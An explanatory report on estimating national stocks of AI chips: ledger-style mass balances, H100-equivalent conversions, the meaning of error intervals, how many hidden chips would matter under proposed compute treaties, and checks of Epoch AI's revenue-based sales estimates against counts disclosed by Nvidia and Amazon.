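# Error budgets and mass-balance checks in estimates of national AI chip stocks

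## What an AI chip account contains and how it should balance

AI chips are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium line and the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. No government or company publishes a count of the AI chips inside a given country, so researchers estimate the number from records kept for other purposes, such as quarterly earnings reports and trade data.

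An AI chip account is a ledger of estimates. It adds up the chips a country makes or imports and subtracts those it exports or scraps, and the result should equal what the country holds. Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts of plutonium for decades. An agreement to limit AI computing power might need one for chips, because a country's declaration is of little use unless someone can check it against another figure.

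### From wafer to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and sends the design to a factory, nearly always one run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. In hundreds of steps, the factory prints many copies of the circuit onto a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. The think tank IAPS describes the next steps in its introduction to the process, *How AI Chips Are Made*. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies and tests them. Some don't work because of contamination or equipment faults, and the share that does work is called the yield.

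A working logic die, the piece that does the arithmetic, becomes an AI chip only when it is packaged with fast memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC for final packaging, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from public evidence. TSMC joins the dies and memory using a process called CoWoS. In an H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, six memory stacks surround the logic die. The finished chip then goes into a server, and the server into a data-centre rack.

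Every stage produces something that an outsider can try to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, for example, estimates the logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM that the leading designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Even accurate counts will differ from stage to stage, because some dies and packages fail and time passes between one stage and the next.

The delay between sale and use can by itself change a chip count substantially. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install after delivery, though by late 2025 the wait was down to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million of those were running, and if they take two, about 12 million were. Counting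 chips when they are sold rather than when they start running can therefore raise the total by the equivalent of up to 8 million H100s.

A country's AI chip stock should be defined as the chips physically inside the country on a given date, whether they are running or still in crates, and regardless of who owns or rents them.

### Stocks, flows and the H100-equivalent

A stock is a quantity on a given date, and a flow is a quantity over a period. The main public dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, records flows as estimated quarterly deliveries of each chip. Adding up the quarters gives cumulative sales, which researchers use as a stand-in for the world stock.

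Units are a poor measure of either, because chips differ so much in power. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

The rating counts "dense" operations, meaning that it does not assume the chip can save work by skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rating, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Converting to H100e can reverse a ranking by number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s, a chip weakened to comply with US export rules for China, and 329,000 H100s and H200s, but the H20s came to only 54,000 H100e.

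By late 2025, the leading designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips, and the computing power sold was also roughly 20 million H100e. Readers of the published totals can easily confuse the two figures, which match by coincidence because a large number of weak chips offset Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Chip counts also depend on how a source defines a chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but he was counting the two dies in each package separately. The usual count, which treats each package as one chip, is 3 million.

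H100e also depends on manufacturers' specifications, which can differ from performance in practice and are unsettled for some chips. Published 16-bit ratings for variants of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. If the exact number of 910Bs in China were known but the mix of variants were not, the highest estimate of their H100e total would still be about 40 percent above the lowest.

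### The balance

For any country and any period, the following must hold:

opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements = closing stock

Suppose a country starts the year with 1.0 million H100e, makes 0.5 million, imports 0.7 million, exports 0.1 million and scraps 0.1 million. It should end the year with 2.0 million. If inspectors count only 1.8 million in its data centres, the missing 0.2 million is the residual. Hidden chips, an overestimate of imports or unrecorded scrapping of old chips would each explain it.

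The check can reveal errors only if someone measures the closing stock separately. Existing estimates lack that measurement and derive the closing stock from the other terms, so the equation always balances. Lists of known data centres provide a lower bound at best. US Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted one such list, told readers to treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

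| Term | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Last period's closing stock, errors included | Estimated |
| Domestic production | A few company disclosures, analysts' reports, supplies of wafers and memory | Mostly estimated |
| Imports | Customs records, often in dollars rather than chips | Declared part observed, smuggled part hidden |
| Exports | Customs records at both ends | Declared part observed, smuggled part hidden |
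| Retirements | Assumptions about lifespan | Estimated, often set to zero |
| Closing stock | A physical count, if inspectors make one | Otherwise calculated from the rest |

Domestic production can occasionally be taken almost directly from company reports. The Chinese designer Cambricon stated in its annual report that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, across all its products. An account based on sales alone would miss the difference of about 10,000 units, which presumably stayed in the company's inventory and so in China. Huawei discloses much less. Epoch AI estimates from analysts' reports that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have been counting only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, but a fourfold disagreement about the country's largest producer still makes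 an account of domestic production uncertain.

Some of the people who know the true import figure are trying to conceal it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power.

Retirements matter less for now. Epoch AI does not model them, reasoning that chips last for several years and that sales have grown too fast for older chips to make up much of the total. The Nvidia and Google chips in its table for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If all of them had been retired by the end of 2025, the world total of 20 million would fall by 8 percent. Real losses must be smaller, since many of those chips are probably still in use.

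### Made, held and undeclared

People often run together three quantities that call for different evidence.

The number of AI chips made worldwide is the easiest to estimate. A handful of companies design nearly all of them, several report their revenue every quarter, and imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole.

A single country's stock is harder to estimate than the world total, because the total has to be divided among countries. According to Epoch AI's import data, which combine customs records with figures for domestic production, 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Ten percent of a world total of 20 million H100e is 2 million. An error of 1 million H100e is 5 percent of the world total, but half of a stock that size if it all falls on one country. Gaps in coverage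 matter for the same reason. Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's in-house chips and several smaller makers, such as Intel and Cerebras, and judges that together they account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Leaving them out has a modest effect on the world total but could seriously distort a national account, depending on where the chips went.

The number of chips a country left undeclared is its true stock minus its declaration. This is a separate quantity from the number smuggled, because China's declaration may well include chips smuggled past US export controls and may omit legally obtained chips from domestic factories. Estimates of smuggling therefore help determine the size of the national stock, but help only indirectly with the size of the undeclared part.

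Rented chips count toward the stock of the country where they are located. If a Chinese company rents a thousand H100s in a Malaysian data centre, they are part of Malaysia's stock. Epoch AI uses the same rule in its smuggling estimate, which covers chips physically moved into China and excludes Chinese customers' use of cloud computing abroad. The rule suits inspection because an inspector can visit a building, but a national stock can understate the computing power available to a country's companies.

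Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts chips by the company that owns them, but most leading AI developers own few of the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e, mostly rented. Google owned about 5 million, but roughly half of its computing power for machine learning went to its cloud business. Estimating a national stock from a list of chip owners or users also requires knowing where the chips are.

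### What a 90% interval means

Estimators usually attach a range to each figure. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which means the estimator sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

Suppose an inspector opens 100 of a campus's 10,000 server cabinets at random and finds an average of 64 chips per cabinet, with a standard deviation (σ, the usual measure of spread) of 10 chips between cabinets. Averaging over 100 cabinets reduces σ by a factor of √100, to 1 chip. Multiplying by 10,000 cabinets gives an estimate of 640,000 chips for the campus, with a σ of 10,000. For a normal distribution, the 90% interval extends 1.645σ to each side of the estimate, for a total width of 3.29σ. Here it runs from 623,550 to 656,450 chips. Opening 400 cabinets instead of 100 would halve σ.

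Most intervals for AI chips are produced differently. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing its revenue by the price of a chip. Nvidia does not publish prices, so Epoch AI's researchers read press and analyst reports and settled on a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. For the GB200, a later product, they chose $33,000 to $42,000 and described this as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a random value from each such range and calculates the number of chips. Epoch AI explains, for its related estimates of developers' computing power, that the published interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

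The inspector's interval rests on a random sample and the analyst's on a considered opinion about prices, though the two look the same on paper. Opening more cabinets adds evidence, while running more simulation draws only smooths the arithmetic. The analyst's opinion can also be wrong. At the end of January 2026, Epoch AI noted in its table that its researchers were "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. About a week later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million.

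In most of Epoch AI's intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, which corresponds to a σ of about 21 percent (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3.29). The interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 is much narrower, at 676,000 to 930,000, or a σ near 10 percent. For Google's TPUv7 a year later, the upper bound is more than three times the lower bound. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its intervals for Huawei too literally, and it gives none for Cambricon's shipments.

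### The size of the world stock

More than half of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 were sold in 2025. Cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later reported growth of 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the total to roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

Working forward from the end of 2025 gives the same total. Sales in the last quarter of that year were about 4 million H100e. Epoch AI's latest trend estimate, from October 2026, is that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that pace, the first two quarters of 2026 would add about 5 million and 6 million, bringing the total to 31 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement confirms little beyond the arithmetic.

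Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. An older estimate of 3.3-fold a year, still in circulation, covers the whole period from 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge. Shipments are now very large. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026.

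When the stock grows this fast, the terms of the balance that deserve the most attention are recent production and trade. If the stock multiplies by 2.6 in a year, more than 60 percent of it is less than a year old. A perfect count of the world's AI chips in mid-2025 would have covered less than two-fifths of the computing power sold by mid-2026. The estimate of the rest would depend on how accurately production and trade were tracked over those twelve months.

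## How many hidden chips would matter

An error of 100,000 chips in a national account may be harmless or may make the account useless, depending on what a government could do with that many chips. Judging the error bars therefore requires first deciding how many hidden chips would matter. Nuclear inspectors use a threshold called the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. There is no agreed equivalent for AI chips, and the limits in published proposals imply thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand.

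### What the proposals would forbid

Most proposals that give numbers limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest limit, in a draft treaty for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of models that predate the treaty could use at most 10²³ operations. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

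The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold partly to fit the training limits. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found numerical limits in four, including this one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.) sets the ban at 10²⁵ operations. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) set it at 10²⁷ and also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second respectively. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the caps equal the peak speed of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

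Other researchers leave the number open. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) set the goal of verifying that there are not "many" advanced AI chips at undeclared sites. To roughly estimate the cost of inspections, Baker assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked whether inspectors should watch data centres above 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100e and concluded that nobody could yet say.

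Whatever the overall tolerance for hidden chips, Baker notes that the tolerance for each separate check has to be smaller. If 30,000 hidden chips would be enough for a violation, and inspectors accept an error of 20,000 in the count of factory output and another 20,000 in the count of imports, a government could exploit both errors to hide 40,000.

### Converting operations into chips

The number of chips behind a training run follows from its size and length:

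chips = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, one H100 completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 32,000 H100s, and one of 10²⁷ takes about 320,000.

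The same conversion puts the proposals on a common scale:

| Proposal | Training ban (operations) | H100s to reach it in 90 days | Cluster limits, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 320 | Monitored above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | Licensed above 100, banned above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | Licensed above 1,000, banned above 100,000 |

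The cap on clusters is much stricter than the other rule in *A Narrow Path*. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors enforcing that proposal would need to look for as few as 10,000 hidden chips, far fewer than 320,000.

China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would take 320,000 chips, or 16 percent of that stock. A run of 10²⁶ operations over the same period would take 32,000 chips, or 1.6 percent, and 320 chips would be 0.016 percent. The 90% interval for chips smuggled into China, which is only one term in China's balance, is about 1.3 million H100e wide. That is four times the number of chips needed for the larger run and 40 times the number needed for the smaller one.

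A violator willing to wait longer needs far fewer chips, and using newer chips reduces the number further. The next table keeps utilisation at 40 percent and counts a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

| Length of run | 10²⁶ on H100s | 10²⁶ on Blackwells | 10²⁷ on H100s | 10²⁷ on Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 39,000 | 960,000 | 390,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 13,000 | 320,000 | 130,000 |
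| 1 year | 7,900 | 3,200 | 79,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40,000 | 16,000 |

The number of chips needed also depends on the assumed arithmetic precision and utilisation. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic and the 50 percent utilisation that Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic", the 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 13,000 H100s instead of 32,000. Inspectors have to plan for a competent opponent, so the lower figure is the safer target.

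Cost would not stop a determined government. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions to get around an agreement.

A government could also divide the chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could together carry out a training run that needs 100,000, and that a state could afford it even if the split raised the cost by 30 percent. Researchers disagree about how large a single site could stay hidden. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100e, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, treats dispersed training as a problem for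 such searches, but points out that a very dispersed network would probably need many accomplices. The layout makes no difference to a national chip account, because 20 hidden sites of 5,000 chips leave the same gap in the total as one site of 100,000.

### Training a model, running it, or catching up with a rival

All these figures assume the danger lies in training a new model. Once a dangerous model exists, a much smaller number of chips would matter. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is enough to hold one copy of those weights.

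No national account could detect that the 16 H100s needed to run one copy of a model were missing from a stock of 2 million chips. If the danger comes from many copies running, an account might detect the missing chips. Barnett is most concerned about models that can automate AI research, because they could speed up progress without a large training run. The 32,000 H100s from the training example could run 2,000 copies, each able to handle many tasks at once. An agreement meant to prevent 200 copies from secretly working on AI research would require an account that can detect 3,200 missing chips.

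Rival governments might care less about any particular use than about who has more computing power. On the shares given earlier, the United States has about 14.4 million H100e and China has 2 million, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Another 32,000 hidden in China would lower the ratio only to 7.1, and lowering it to 6 would take 400,000. Epoch AI notes that its median estimate for smuggling into China, 660,000 H100e, is comparable to the total computing power that xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time.

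A target based on the balance between states depends on what the agreement does to the declared chips. Hiding 100,000 H100e would barely alter the balance if each side still had millions running, but it would double one side's computing power if both had shut down all but 100,000. Scher and colleagues reject proportions as a guide, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right about a banned training run, which takes the same number of chips whether the country has 1 million others or 10 million.

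### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 32,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in a year, 3,600 in two years and 1,200 in three. Barnett cites estimates that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year, and at the top of that range the same model would take about 540 H100s in a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

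Better hardware further reduces the number of physical chips that would matter. Stating the target in H100e accounts for this, but not for better algorithms.

Meanwhile, the stock in which someone could hide the chips is growing. Suppose a country's stock of 2 million H100e grows by a factor of 2.6 in a year, as the world total recently did, while the requirement falls by a factor of three. The target would shrink from 32,000 in 2 million (1.6 percent) to about 11,000 in 5.2 million (0.2 percent), so the account would have to become nearly eight times as precise.

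A limit on operations must also fall to keep the same capabilities out of reach. In an emergency, the head of the draft treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. The draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient. If governments could enforce that restriction, the limits would not have to fall as quickly.

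An agreement aimed only at the most capable models of the day could instead raise its limit over time, because the leading developers keep using more computing power. A fixed limit would cover a growing amount of ordinary work. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

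### How reliable and how fast the test must be

A target for how many hidden chips a test should detect also needs a standard for how well the test must perform. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning that is both "early" and "reliable" but puts no number on either. Statisticians would split reliability into the chance of missing hidden chips and the chance of a false alarm.

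Detection probability is the chance that a test flags a real violation of a given size. Baker's costing used a goal of 90 percent and a formula for random checks:

checks = ln(1 − detection probability) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ declared chips)

If a country declares 2 million chips and 32,000 of them are not where it says they are, inspectors who look for 143 chips chosen at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 320 are missing, they need about 14,400 checks for the same chance, roughly a hundred times as many. Inspectors draw their sample from the list of declared chips, so these checks can expose only chips that the country declared and then moved. Only an independent estimate of the stock could point to chips it never declared.

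False-alarm probability is the chance that a test flags an honest account. At 5 percent per test, an honest country tested every quarter would have a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year and an 87 percent chance in ten years, if the errors in different quarters are independent. At 1 percent per test, the ten-year figure is 33 percent. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by waiting for a larger discrepancy before they act, but they will then miss more real violations, and only better data can reduce both kinds of error.

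Timeliness is the time between a violation and its detection, and the longest acceptable delay depends on how many chips are missing. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so to detect the chips before the run finishes, inspectors would have to find 32,000 hidden H100s within 90 days or 7,900 within a year. Scher and colleagues propose that countries update their chip registers at least every 90 days. A government that diverted 32,000 installed H100s just after one update could finish its run by the time the next was due. Testing more often would help against a quick violation like this, but if a test can't detect 7,900 missing chips, repeating it won't catch the slower one.

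Arms control has sometimes worked on a much longer timescale. Baker reports that the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the missile, and judges that this was probably before Russia gained a substantial advantage. In five years, about 1,600 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations.

The pressure to act quickly makes a false accusation more likely. Penalties under the draft treaty start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and could extend to disabling a country's chips, so an honest government could lose working data centres because analysts had the price of a chip wrong. That government might then leave the agreement, and other members would have reason to doubt the next alarm even if it was real.

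Suppose 20 countries submit accounts and one is cheating. A test that detects cheating 90 percent of the time and falsely flags an honest country 5 percent of the time will produce, on average, 0.9 true alarms and 0.95 false ones per round, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. An alarm may justify questions or an inspection, but it is far too weak a basis for sanctions.

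## Estimating chip sales from company accounts and testing the result against disclosed counts

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by price, one chip model at a time:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × share from that chip ÷ average price

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, so a mistake in this calculation directly affects the estimate of the world stock. Companies occasionally disclose actual counts, which can be compared with the estimate.

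### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells all of its mainstream AI chips through its data centre division. Most of the division's revenue comes from "compute", mainly GPUs, and the rest comes from networking, the switches and cables that connect the GPUs. Epoch AI starts its estimate from the compute figure.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
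| 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters (to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia published no explicit split for 2022, so the first compute figure assumes a share of 75 percent. The others come from Nvidia's accounts.

Compute revenue includes some software and rented cloud computing, which must be subtracted to estimate chip sales. In 2024 these brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 percent of the total. If the true share were at either end of that range, the chip count would change by only about 2 percent.

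Dividing the rest among chip models takes more judgement. Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by model, but its executives sometimes give partial figures on earnings calls. They said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and "nearly 70%" of data centre compute revenue in the following quarter. The Hopper-generation H100 and the similar H200 brought in about 80 percent of revenue in 2023 and 2024. Versions weakened for the Chinese market made up around 15 percent of revenue while they were legal to export.

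The last step requires a price for each chip. Epoch AI uses the ranges below, and the final column gives the σ for each if the range is treated as a 90% interval.

| Chip | Period | Price range | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (the H100's predecessor) | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 12% |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 8% |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 8% |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 9% |
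| H800 (for China) | 2022–2023 | $25,000–35,000 | 10% |
| H20 (for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 12% |
| H20 (for China) | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | 8% |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 | 7% |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | 8% |

Hopper chips sold outside China make a good worked example. Epoch AI estimates that they earned Nvidia about $126 billion through October 2025. Most of that is easy to trace, since 80 percent of compute revenue for fiscal 2024 and 2025 comes to $113 billion. The count then depends on the price:

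$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

$126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million chips

Published reports support both prices, but the choice between them changes the count by 840,000 chips, about 26 times the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations.

### Where the errors come in

Price is the largest source of uncertainty for a well-documented chip. In 2024 it contributed a σ of about 8 percent to the estimate for the H100 and H200. The total σ for that estimate was about 10 percent in the third quarter of the year. Buyers negotiate prices in private, and it is often unclear from press reports whether a price covers the chip alone or its share of a server. Nvidia has also never said how many Hopper chips were H200s, which have more memory and probably cost about $4,000 more.

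A mistake in the product mix can do more damage, because a dollar buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. At mid-range 2025 prices, $1 billion buys about 27,000 GB200s, equivalent to roughly 67,000 H100e, or 88,000 H20s, equivalent to only 13,000 H100e. Reassigning $1 billion of revenue from GB200s to H20s would more than triple the estimated number of chips but cut their computing power by four-fifths. The split also leaves out some products. Epoch AI sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data centre chip, to zero for lack of data. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023, and dividing that revenue by the price of an H100 would overcount H100s by 65,000 to 100,000.

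Nvidia also sells some complete servers, so its compute revenue includes payment for parts other than chips. An eight-GPU H100 server cost about 38 percent more than its GPUs, so other parts made up 28 percent of the price. If such servers were 20 percent of revenue, as one 2023 article estimated, the other parts accounted for 5 to 6 percent of revenue. The adjustment is harder for Blackwell, which Nvidia's customers mostly install in racks of 72 GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 to 3.5 million, and the bank HSBC at $2.6 million. Some of that money goes to Nvidia's networking business and some to other suppliers. Epoch AI tries to account for this by widening its price ranges.

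Differences in quarter dates cause a smaller error. Nvidia's quarters end in January, April, July and October, and Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each Nvidia quarter. With steady growth of 20 percent a quarter, this assumption shifts a calendar quarter's figure by less than half a percent. The error can be much larger when a product launches. If a new chip sold 90,000 units between August and October, all of them in October, the method would assign 60,000 to the third calendar quarter, although none were sold in it. The cumulative total would be right again by the end of the year.

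Revenue also excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold, so Epoch AI uses the company's inventories to account for them when it estimates production.

### Where companies disclose less

For AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips sold on the open market, even the revenue is uncertain, because AMD reports one data centre figure that combines its Instinct AI chips with its ordinary server processors. AMD said Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 but gave no such total for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct brought in 25 to 40 percent of the division's $3.24 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The upper figure is 1.6 times the lower, even before accounting for uncertainty in prices. Prices are also less certain. The range for the MI325X, which AMD was selling at the time, is $10,000 to $20,000, so $1 billion of sales could mean 50,000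 chips or 100,000.

Google mostly uses its TPUs itself, so Epoch AI cannot estimate their number from Google's sales revenue. It uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, instead. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors, and 65 to 70 percent of that, or $8 to 8.5 billion, came from custom AI chips. The other large customer, Meta, spent about $987 million, a figure disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.

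Nobody publishes the price of a TPU either, so Epoch AI builds one from the estimated cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts, plus Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Broadcom's margin is probably between 50 and 65 percent. Uncertainty about the margin affects the price estimate more than uncertainty about the cost, since a chip that costs $5,000 would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent. The model's final price range is $9,800 to $14,700. Outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000, so $1 billion would buy 125,000 chips at the lowest price and about 77,000 at the highest. The estimated split between TPU generations relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts.

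### How the estimates compare with disclosed counts

In October 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave figures for Blackwell and Hopper, both of which exclude China. Amazon gave a count for its Trainium2 in February 2026.

| Chip | Estimate | Disclosed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Hopper and Blackwell together | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
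| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

The two Nvidia errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips, but less so in computing power. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the disclosed chips total 11.5 million H100e and the estimated chips total about 10.7 million, or 7 percent less.

Epoch AI suggests that its model may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. That could explain about half of the Blackwell error. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent roughly $9 billion, which would buy about 220,000 Blackwells and raise the estimate to 2.76 million. Huang counted dies, and by that measure the estimate would be 5.5 million, which would only just round to his 6 million. Epoch AI thinks a chief executive is more likely to round such a figure down than up.

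The model's prices may also be too high. At the midpoints of its price ranges, its 2.54 million Blackwells correspond to about $100 billion of revenue. Dividing that by 3 million chips gives about $33,000 per chip, but the low ends of the ranges average about $35,000 across the model's mix of GB200s and GB300s. So if the revenue is right, the true average price was below the low end of the model's range.

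It is not entirely clear which months the disclosure covers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) describes the 6 million as shipments over the past four quarters, while CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) describes them as shipped "so far this year". The two counts could differ by as many as 300,000 chips, roughly the number that produced the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. If Huang left those chips out, the model's shortfall was 23 percent rather than 15 percent.

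Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from data centres because Amazon disclosed too little revenue detail to calculate it from revenue and price. The version of *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) current in early January 2026 used satellite data and company statements to put 1.3 million Trainium2s at two campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI judged this to be about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million and a "plausible range" of 2 to 3 million.

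A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". On its earnings call it said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*, so the figure is a minimum. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and Epoch AI suggests allowing an error of about 10 percent for such ambiguity. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 1.1 million chips (about 730,000 H100e).

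The guess about the campuses' share seems to have caused most of the error. Epoch AI later estimated that the two sites had about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, or 74 percent of Amazon's total. On those figures, the first estimate overcounted the chips at the sites by 26 percent, and understating the sites' share inflated the total by a further 42 percent.

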